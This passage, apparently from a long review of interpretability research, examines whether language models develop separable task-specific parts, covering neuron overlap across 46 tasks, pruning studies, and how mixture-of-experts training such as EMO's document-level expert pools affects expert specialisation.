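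Low overlap is just as easy to misread, because different components can evidently do similar work. Hanna and colleagues found circuits for ten tasks in five models. Half of the tasks concerned the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and half concerned its use, such as reasoning or recalling facts. The circuits overlapped little, even between two tasks about form. Hanna and colleagues then ran each circuit on the other tasks, replacing the activations outside it with activations from an altered prompt. Circuits for one task about form performed better on other tasks about form than on tasks about use.

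This may become more common as models grow, because a larger network has more ways to reach the same answer. When Merullo and colleagues repeated part of their comparison on larger versions of GPT-2, the ring task and Colored Objects shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But several heads that mattered for the ring task in GPT-2 XL copied tokens in Colored Objects too.

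## Whether different tasks use the same neurons

Two tasks can share an MLP block without sharing its neurons, so some researchers compare tasks neuron by neuron. In the largest such comparison, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han and colleagues identified the most important neurons for 46 tasks. Tasks from the same broad domain, such as arithmetic and computer code, shared many more of these neurons than tasks from different domains.

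### Forty-six tasks in four domains

The human brain has largely separate networks for language, formal reasoning, reasoning about the physical world and reasoning about other people's minds. Han and colleagues wanted to know whether language models have a similar division. For each task they wrote pairs of prompts that differ slightly and have different answers:

| Domain | Tasks | Original prompt | Changed prompt |
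|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | "The keys on the table" (are) | "The key on the table" (is) |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | "86 + 15 =" | "86 + 16 =" |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | A rubber duck in a bath (floats) | An iron chain in a pool (sinks) |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali won the competition (joyful) | Ali lost the competition (sad) |

The formal tasks cover arithmetic, logic and short Python programs. Neuroscientists haven't yet tested many of these exact tasks on people, so some of the assignments to domains are educated guesses.

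The six models had 24 to 123 billion parameters, and all had received extra training to follow instructions. Han and colleagues used a model's results on a task only if it answered both prompts correctly in at least 60% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They scored each neuron with much the same estimate as Li and Subramani, multiplying the difference between its activations on the two prompts by the slope of the model's preference for the original answer. They measured both at the last token of the prompt, added up the scores over all of a task's pairs, and kept the top 0.1% of the model's neurons.

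### How many neurons two tasks share

The average Jaccard overlap was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. If two sets of equal size have a Jaccard overlap of J, each shares a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of its members with the other. Two tasks in the same domain therefore shared about 23% of their top neurons, and two tasks in different domains shared about 6%.

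Mistral Small, the smallest of the six models, has 1.3 million neurons, so each task's set contained 1,311. Two tasks in the same domain shared about 260 neurons, and two in different domains shared about 80. Two random sets would share one or two, a Jaccard overlap of about 0.05%.

All six models showed the same pattern. When Han and colleagues had a program sort the tasks into four groups using only the overlaps, the groups closely matched the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78 (1 is a perfect match and about 0 is a random one). The domains mostly used different neurons in the same middle and late layers, although language neurons were also common in the early layers.

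The division is sharpest among the most important neurons. With the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, the overlaps were 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, compared with about 2.6% expected for random sets. Larger sets always overlap more, but these figures also suggest that many neurons with smaller effects contribute to several kinds of task.

### Giving the neurons misleading values

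To check that the neurons matter, Han and colleagues took the top neurons for one task, such as addition, and ran the model on another, such as predicting what a short program prints. During this run, they set those neurons to the values they would have on a changed version of the program. If the original program prints 19 and the changed one prints 48, the neurons then carry information that points to 48.

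Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The same-domain drop was largest for formal reasoning, at 32.0 points. For social reasoning it was only 7.9 points, and the difference from other domains was not statistically significant.

These drops overstate how much the models need the neurons, because the intervention adds misleading information as well as removing useful information. Han and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen2.5-32B with the neurons set to their average activations, which mostly just removes information:

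| Source of the neurons | Misleading values: same domain | Misleading values: other domains | Average values: same domain | Average values: other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 points | 0.4 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

The contrast between domains remains, but the model can evidently still do most of what it does without these neurons. They are probably the most specialised members of larger groups rather than complete modules.

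Disabling more neurons has more visible effects. Han and colleagues set 5% of the same model's neurons to zero and asked it how a rubber band changes after several days in a hot car. With the language neurons disabled, the model still got the physics right but made grammatical errors. It wrote good English but drew the wrong conclusions when the physical-reasoning neurons were disabled instead. This illustrates separate functions, but with only one question.

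### Could vocabulary explain the groups?

Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, such as words for objects and materials in physical tasks or people and feelings in social ones, so the groups might reflect only what the prompts are about. To test this, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts. Grouping by shared words matched the four domains poorly, with a Rand index of 0.12. The best measure of similarity, which compares the meanings of whole sentences, reached 0.39, half the score for grouping by neurons.

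They also found that tasks in the same domain shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict. The estimated effect of the domain was 0.38 to 0.47 after allowing for simpler measures of similarity, but only 0.14 after allowing for sentence meaning. Meaning therefore probably accounts for a good part of the pattern, though not all of it.

Their other control was the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters. It answered both prompts correctly in 77% of the language pairs but in fewer than 10% of the pairs in every other domain. The overlaps in GPT-2 separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues point out that GPT-2 represents the meanings of social and physical words, so those meanings alone can't produce the groups.

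The GPT-2 result is good evidence that the prompts and scoring method alone don't create the groups. It is weaker evidence about meaning, because GPT-2 usually ranked the same answer higher for both prompts in a pair. If a model's output barely changes between two prompts, its scores may be mostly noise and wouldn't reveal any groups.

### What the prompt pairs can miss

In most pairs, the two prompts set the same task and differ only in content. If a neuron signals that the task is addition and has an activation of 5 on both "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =", its score is (5 − 5) × slope = 0, however much the answer depends on it. The method can therefore miss neurons that encode only the task, including any that help form a task vector. This limitation is inferred from the formula, and Han and colleagues did not test it. A few of their tasks avoid it because the instruction changes, for instance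 from sorting in ascending order to descending order.

The study therefore mainly identifies neurons that process the content the answer depends on. In the earlier example of "double" and "add 2", this method could find the neurons that handle the number but miss whatever switches between the rules, which is the focus of the argument about changing goals.

The groups also follow broad domains, while a prompt sets a particular task, such as adding or sorting. Two tasks in the same domain still differed in about 77% of their top neurons, so individual tasks may have parts of their own. The ablations can't show whether they do, because Han and colleagues tested each task's neurons only on other tasks. The ablations do show that neurons found with one formal task strongly affect other formal tasks, which is evidence for machinery shared by a family of tasks.

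Han and colleagues also conclude that specialisation doesn't require pressure to save energy. This seems right. Active neurons use energy in a brain, which could favour separate groups, but the next-token loss doesn't penalise a model for using more neurons. They also suggest that the need to avoid interference may be enough to produce specialisation. That remains untested, because they compared finished models and did not vary the tasks in training.

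### Code, languages and academic subjects

An earlier attempt to separate abilities used pruning, or deleting parts of a network. In 2023 a researcher tried to remove coding ability from Meta's OPT and Galactica models while keeping their other abilities, and also tried the reverse. To remove coding ability, the researcher compared how often each neuron was active on code and on general text, deleted the neurons whose activity was most skewed towards code, tested the model and repeated the process.

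The researcher scored the results on a scale where 0% means both abilities decline together and 100% means one disappears before the other declines. Code and general text scored about 65 to 75% in larger models. Python and other programming languages were much harder to separate, at 20 to 35%. Deleting MLP neurons separated abilities better than deleting parts of attention heads, which suggested that heads are more general. But the procedure ignored how attention patterns are computed, so it may have missed specialised heads.

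Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, tested both broad and narrow divisions in three newer models with up to 7 billion parameters. They measured each neuron's preference for a domain as

share = average activation in that domain / sum of its average activations in all four domains.

Armstrong and colleagues counted a neuron as strongly selective if its share in one domain exceeded 0.6, compared with 0.25 in each of the four domains for a neuron with no preference. Of 939,008 neurons, none was strongly selective for a group of academic subjects, such as biomedicine or quantitative reasoning. Around 1% were strongly selective when the domains were English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code.

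Disabling the 2% of neurons with the strongest preference for a language or for code raised the loss on that kind of text by 1.8 to 3.4 nats more than disabling random neurons did, but had almost no effect on the other kinds. Disabling the code neurons also lowered accuracy on mathematical word problems by 16 to 24 percentage points more than disabling random neurons did. The problems were in English, but disabling the English neurons usually lowered accuracy much less. This fits Han and colleagues' finding that arithmetic and code share neurons.

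Armstrong and colleagues argue that separate neurons form only where parts of the training data use different tokens. English and Chinese texts have few tokens in common, so training on them updates different weights, while questions about biology and physics share much of their vocabulary. If this is right, the separation comes from differences in the input, and a change of task alone isn't enough to produce it.

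The evidence doesn't establish such a strict rule, because Armstrong and colleagues did not vary the training data. The neurons for different academic subjects weren't completely mixed, either. Disabling a subject's neurons lowered performance by 12 to 18 points on its own questions and by 3 to 8 points on the others. Han and colleagues found separate neurons for physical and social reasoning even though both sets of prompts were in English. The difference probably comes largely from the measurements, because average activity over a whole text reflects its vocabulary, while Han and colleagues' scores reflect influence on the answer.

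### Sorting every neuron into a module

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, did not choose the domains in advance. They recorded the activity of every MLP neuron in three Qwen2.5 models on 7,000 instructions from seven categories, including coding, translation and ethics. An algorithm then sorted the neurons and the instructions into modules at the same time, aiming to maximise

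average activation inside the modules × balance of module sizes.

The balance term prevents one module from absorbing nearly everything. The algorithm moves each neuron, then each instruction, to the module that raises the score most, and repeats until nothing moves. When a model with 3 billion parameters was split into ten modules, one was for algorithmic programming. With 20 modules, code debugging and systems programming had their own modules. Some modules followed the form of the request, such as one for short, direct queries.

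These results are weak evidence that the model has separate parts, because the algorithm has to put every neuron in exactly one module, even in a network where every neuron serves many functions. Its modules were also only slightly more informative than those from a standard clustering method. In the largest model, a simple classifier could identify an instruction's category 75% of the time from the activity of ten modules, compared with 71% for standard clustering. Yu and colleagues measured only activity, so we don't know whether disabling the programming module would harm programming.

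### Overlap before any training

These researchers all studied finished models, so they couldn't tell how much of the organisation came from training. In *Pre-carved Niches*, Li and Li (2026) trained a model with 410 million parameters from random weights and applied Han and colleagues' scoring method at every step. They kept the top 1% of neurons (983) for each task and measured overlap as the fraction of those 983 that two tasks shared, so their percentages aren't comparable with the Jaccard figures.

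They focused on three grammar tasks in which the model has to match a noun to a word such as "that" or "those". One uses regular nouns ("that boy"), one uses irregular nouns ("that axis"), and one puts an adjective between the two words ("this bad dish"). Before any training, the regular and irregular tasks already shared 15.3% of their top neurons, while each shared less than 3% with the adjective task. Random sets of neurons would share 1%.

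Li and Li argue that random sets are the wrong baseline, because tasks share some neurons in the early layers whatever their content. They instead use 4.2%, the average overlap between the adjective task and the other two after one step of training, which makes the initial overlap 3.6 times the baseline rather than 15 times. The 4.2% comes from three similar tasks in one small model, so it can't simply replace the random baseline for the 46 tasks. But it is a good reason to be cautious about the 3.0% overlap between domains. That overlap is 60 times what random sets would give, and much of it may have nothing to do with shared reasoning.

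A network with random weights can't have learned grammar, so the initial overlap probably comes from the prompts. In both the regular and the irregular task, the last word before the answer changes, for example from "that" to "those", and many of the same neurons would react to this change in any sentence. In the adjective task, that word is the adjective, which stays the same. The first MLP block in this type of model processes only the current token, so all its neurons should score zero on that task, and they did. Li and Li leave the cause open, partly because a random word inserted in the same place did not have this effect.

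### Two jumps, and what they mean for selection

Training then increased the overlap in two jumps. In one run, the regular and irregular tasks shared 13 to 16% of their top neurons until step 18, when the overlap rose by 6.7 points. It rose by another 15.4 points at step 80, after about 170 million tokens, and then stayed between 53 and 61% for several steps. The other run had jumps at similar times. The exact sizes of the jumps are uncertain because the measurements alternated between two set-ups, which by itself made the figures rise and fall.

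The group of shared neurons changed during that run. Of the 2,303 neurons that belonged to it at some point, only 165 were members at both step 24 and step 80, and 1,124 joined or left at least three times. Overlap can therefore stay high even as many neurons join and leave the group.

Li and Li reject the idea that the modules arose because training favoured avoiding interference, since the division is there before learning starts. They are right about the initial overlap, but the overlap more than tripled during training, which the starting weights alone can't explain. The interference argument also predicts that unlike tasks will separate, whereas Li and Li mostly followed two similar tasks that came to share more neurons.

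The experiment also implies that researchers need to know how much structure the same method finds in an untrained model before they attribute a trained model's modules to changing goals. GPT-2 can't serve as that control for the 46-task study because it is trained. One of the six large models with random weights would be a more direct comparison.

Li and Li also tested four physical-reasoning tasks, which the model had barely begun to learn. These tasks shared hardly more neurons with each other than with tasks from other domains. Han and colleagues likewise found no separate groups for the kinds of reasoning that GPT-2 couldn't do. Domain groups may therefore appear only once a model learns the tasks, but two short runs of one small model can't show how the reasoning domains would separate.

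### Shared components, specialised neurons

These results are compatible with Li and Subramani's finding that different tasks mostly rely on the same heads and MLP blocks. In Llama 3.1 70B, the top 0.1% is 2,294 neurons, an average of about 29 in each of the 80 MLP blocks. Two tasks could each use 29 neurons in every block, and so rely on all the same blocks, without sharing any neurons.

Blocks also contain many neurons that are useful for several domains. When Han and colleagues gave misleading values to the top 0.1% of a task's neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy in other domains fell by 2 points, and with the top 5% it fell by 17. Disabling a whole block removes both specialised and widely useful neurons, so it can harm every task even if the tasks use quite different neurons for their most distinctive steps.

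Heads and neurons also do different work. Given "3 + 8 =" and "The capital of Denmark is", the same head might bring "8" or "Denmark" to the last position, where different neurons would help produce "11" or "Copenhagen". The tasks would then share the head but use specialised neurons. This fits the copying heads in GPT-2 Medium and the pruning results from 2023. However, Han and colleagues scored only neurons, so their study can't show whether the 46 tasks share heads.

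It is less clear what the specialised neurons specialise in. Li and Subramani found that few neurons recur from one example of a task to the next, whereas Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the examples. With that method, a neuron that scores 10 on each of 10 examples and nothing on the other 990 would total 100 and outrank a neuron that scores 0.05 on all 1,000, which would total 50. A task's top neurons may therefore include many that each handle particular content, such as certain numbers or names, and few that take part every time the model does the task.

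If so, two tasks could use different neurons because their content differs, even when they follow the same procedure. Combinations of neurons might reveal a common procedure that single neurons hide, much as *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* found that combinations reveal separation between tasks. Li and Subramani tested one version of this idea in Gemma 2 2B, using sparse features instead of neurons. The features that mattered were almost as task-specific as neurons and recurred only slightly more often from one example to the next.

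## Mixture-of-experts models that treat each document as one task

The designers of a mixture-of-experts model divide its neurons into groups before training, so researchers don't have to work out afterwards which neurons belong together, as they do when studying single neurons. Researchers can record which groups a document uses and delete the rest, which makes it easier to test whether training on varied documents produces separable parts.

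### Experts and a router

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the usual single MLP block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The router multiplies the token's vector x by a matrix to get a score for each expert, then turns the scores into probabilities p. The k experts with the highest probabilities process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs:

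Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(x), with the sum running over the k chosen experts,

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. A model built this way can store a great many weights while using only a small share of them for any one token. The attention heads still serve every token.

Most of the ablations described so far tested whether some components were necessary for a task. Deleting every expert except the ones a task uses most is a stricter test, because it shows whether those experts and the attention heads are sufficient. But an expert is a unit of the architecture, and need not be a module in the sense of doing one identifiable job.

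Earlier researchers often decided in advance what each expert was for. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to DEMix layers, which in 2022 gave every domain of text its own expert. Later methods trained a separate model on each domain and merged the results. *DivMoE* (2026) is a recent variant that slices each domain specialist into several experts and lets a token use at most one slice from each specialist. These models have domain-specific parts because their designers put them there, so they can't show whether training on varied documents would produce such parts on its own.

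### One pool of experts per document

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, avoided domain labels and used only the boundaries between documents. During training, all the tokens of a document had to choose their experts from a common pool. In each layer, the model forms the pool like this:

1. The router computes its probabilities for every token in the document.
2. The model averages these probabilities over the document and keeps the d experts with the highest averages.
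3. It sets the probabilities of all other experts to zero and rescales the rest.
4. Each token uses its k most probable experts from the pool.

*EMO* (2026), a post by Ai2, the research institute that released the model, gives the example of a layer with ten experts. Each token uses two experts from a pool of four shared by all the tokens in its document. Another document can have a different pool, and nothing specifies which documents should have similar pools.

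EMO has 128 experts per layer, one of which processes every token, and it activates eight for each token. It uses about 1 billion of its 14 billion parameters at a time. During training, Wang, Bhagia and Min chose the size of each document's expert pool at random, from eight up to the full set. A version trained with a fixed pool of 32 did well with 32 experts but scored only 33.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, with all 128. Random pool sizes raised that score to 38.1%.

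The final model trained on 1 trillion tokens, followed by a closing phase of 50 billion. Wang, Bhagia and Min also trained a standard mixture-of-experts model with the same architecture on the same data, but without the pool rule. With all experts available, the two models scored:

| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
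| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K, school maths problems | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO roughly matched the standard model, as Wang, Bhagia and Min say, but it did slightly worse on four of the five lines, so the rule may slightly reduce performance.

### Keeping a fraction of the experts

For each subject area, such as physics or law, Wang, Bhagia and Min ran example questions through the model, ranked the experts by average routing probability, and deleted all but the highest-ranked ones in each layer. When they kept 32 of the 128 experts, EMO lost about 1 percentage point and the standard model about 10. When they kept 16, EMO lost about 3 points and the standard model about 15. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so a 15-point loss there would leave the standard model little better than guessing.

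The difference persisted when both models received further training on the subject after the deletion. In one maths problem, Harry slept nine hours and James two-thirds as long, and the models had to work out how much longer Harry slept. EMO gave the correct answer, 3, with eight experts per layer. The standard model answered 7 with 32 experts, and with eight it mostly repeated the number 2005.

Wang, Bhagia and Min also took the standard model after its trillion tokens and applied the pool rule only during the closing phase. Its MMLU scores fell between the two extremes:

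| Experts kept per layer | EMO | Rule added only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |

With 32 experts, the late version lost 3.5 points. A constraint applied for about 5% of training produced a good part of the effect, which is strong evidence that the constraint caused it.

### Topics or surface patterns?

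To see what the experts respond to, Wang, Bhagia and Min took the first 100 tokens of 12,000 documents and sorted the tokens into 32 clusters by their routing probabilities. In EMO, the clusters matched subjects such as health, US politics, and film and music reviews, and most tokens of a document fell into the same cluster. In the standard model, the clusters matched types of word, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, and each document's tokens were spread over many clusters. A language model wrote the cluster descriptions, so the labels are approximate.

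A second comparison, which did not depend on those labels, used 24 human-defined domains of web text. For most pairs of domains, the standard model's average expert use had a cosine similarity above 0.6. EMO's similarities were mostly below 0.4, especially in later layers. Neither model separated the domains much in the early layers.

### What the constraint supplied

Both models were trained on the same varied documents, but only the one with the pool rule formed groups of experts that work largely on their own. In this setting, then, variation between documents was not enough to produce separable groups. The pool rule adds pressure towards separation, much as the connection cost did in evolved networks. *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that experts remained generalists under standard training but specialised when an extra loss term rewarded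 different routing for different domains.

Part of EMO's advantage may come from practice, because it worked with restricted pools of experts throughout training, whereas the standard model never had to do without most of its experts. Practice can't be the whole explanation, though. When Wang, Bhagia and Min kept randomly chosen experts, accuracy quickly fell to the level of guessing, so the subset also has to contain the right experts.

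Standard models may also have more experts they could do without than this comparison suggests. *UMoE* (2026) reports that a standard model fine-tuned on one domain still sends a substantial share of its computation to experts that contribute little to that domain, and that deleting them afterwards does little damage on average.

### Does load balancing prevent grouping?

The standard model's training wasn't neutral about grouping. Left alone, a router tends to send most tokens to a few favourite experts, so developers usually add a load-balancing loss,

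n Σ fᵢ Pᵢ, with the sum running over the n experts,

where fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i receives and Pᵢ is its average routing probability. Perfectly even use gives a value of 1.

Suppose a layer has four experts and a router that always picks one with certainty. A computer program uses experts 1 and 2 equally, and a novel uses experts 3 and 4 equally. The loss within either document is 4 × (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = 2. Across both documents together, each expert gets a quarter of the tokens, so the loss is 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. Only the within-document loss therefore penalises this division of labour.

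Many developers have in effect balanced within documents, because their software computes the balancing loss separately on each processor, which holds only a few sequences. In *Demons in the Detail*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared this practice with balancing over the whole batch, using models with up to 43 billion parameters. Under local balancing, experts were used about equally often on code, mathematics and literature. Under whole-batch balancing, some experts were used much more than others in particular domains, without any rule about documents. Several kinds of Chinese text mostly used many of the same experts, which hardly overlapped with those used most for code. Whole-batch balancing also improved the models' predictions.

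So varied documents can produce some specialisation when the balancing loss allows it. But Qiu and colleagues counted how often the models used each expert and did not test whether a subset of experts could work alone. Local balancing also doesn't seem to explain the EMO comparison. Wang, Bhagia and Min's standard model didn't form usable subsets even though it apparently balanced over the whole batch, since they list local balancing among the outdated features of an older model.

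Even whole-batch balancing might interfere with grouping, since it pushes the model to use all its experts equally often. Two studies of much simpler models give conflicting evidence. Candocia, Varma and Davenport (2026), in *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts*, generated data from a known number of clusters, each with its own linear rule, and trained models with more experts than clusters. Without a balancing penalty, routing concentrated on about as many experts as there were clusters, and the surplus experts could be removed without loss of accuracy. With a penalty, routing was more spread out, and experts could no longer be removed without losing accuracy.

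Nandakumar and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on sentences expressing factual relations, with each relation as a task. In a version with 20 tasks and seven experts, routing was diffuse both with and without a balancing loss. Tasks lined up with experts only when an extra loss trained the router to send each task to an assigned expert. Accuracy was similar in all three cases, so the prediction loss did little to favour any of these layouts.

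The difference may arise because a linear expert can hold only one rule, so two clusters with different rules need different experts, while an MLP expert can store facts for several relations. In the earlier example with one adjustable number, separate weights likewise helped only when the shared rule was too simple to fit both tasks. If this explanation is right, removing the balancing loss from a large language model would not by itself produce clean groups, but no one has tested this at EMO's scale.

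### Specialised neurons in mixed experts

A model may have specialised parts even when no separable experts are found, because the parts may not follow the experts' boundaries. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored the neurons inside the experts of six standard models and kept the top 6.25% for each domain. Two samples of text from the same domain shared 58 to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15 to 24%. This agrees with Han and colleagues' finding of domain-specific neurons in their language models.

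For a typical domain, 13 to 23% of the experts held 66 to 83% of the neurons that mattered for that domain alone. But those experts also served other domains, so deleting an expert usually removes neurons useful for several kinds of text.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *RouterInterp*. For each expert, they found the 20 sparse features that best predicted when the model would use it. If an expert had one subject, its features should all concern that subject. In the open model gpt-oss-20b, each expert's features fell into about 11 clusters of meaning, compared with about 17 for random features. Lasy and colleagues argue that combining unrelated subjects in one expert is efficient, because subjects that rarely appear together rarely interfere. If so, the need to avoid interference doesn't always favour separate parts.

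Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, also got mixed results when they deleted experts from a much larger model, the 218-billion-parameter Command A+. They chose families of 16 experts for mathematics, code, general knowledge, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish before running any ablations. A family counted as selective if deleting it harmed its own domain at least three times as much as any other domain.

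Only the Arabic family passed reliably. Deleting it raised the loss on Arabic by 1.80 nats and on other languages by at most 0.43. Deleting the mathematics family lowered accuracy by 16 points on mathematics and 11 on general questions, but the tests had only 25 and 80 questions, respectively. Arabic has its own script, so the Arabic result fits Armstrong and colleagues' suggestion that separate parts form most readily where the tokens differ.

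Some experts in standard models are also used for nearly every kind of input. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) calls them a "standing committee" and looks for experts that rank among the most used in more than 80% of domains. These experts may be task-general machinery, but frequent use alone doesn't prove it.

### Is a document a task?

The pool rule groups whatever stays the same throughout a document, usually its subject and style. A health article may also contain a sum, a translated phrase and a list to continue. The rule makes all of these use the article's pool, while the same sum in a sports report uses a different pool. That could encourage several topic-specific copies of arithmetic where an unconstrained model would have one. Documents on different topics can still share the attention heads and the expert that processes every token.

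EMO's behaviour at the start of a document also suggests that its expert groups follow the kind of text. It uses a dedicated group for the first token, then usually settles into a pattern that lasts for the rest of the document. One token can suggest that a text is about health or politics, but it rarely shows which rule the text will follow, such as "double" or "add 2". EMO kept its full score on GSM8K with only 16 experts per layer, but this doesn't show whether the groups follow the kind of text or the ability it requires, because school maths problems are distinctive in both.

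Standard routers don't follow the task closely either. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, point out that a router is a linear map, so tokens with similar internal states must go to similar experts. They ran written solutions to 30 competition maths problems through three mixture-of-experts models. Solutions to the same problem written by different language models shared about 60% of their most-used experts, roughly the same share as solutions to different problems written by the same language model.
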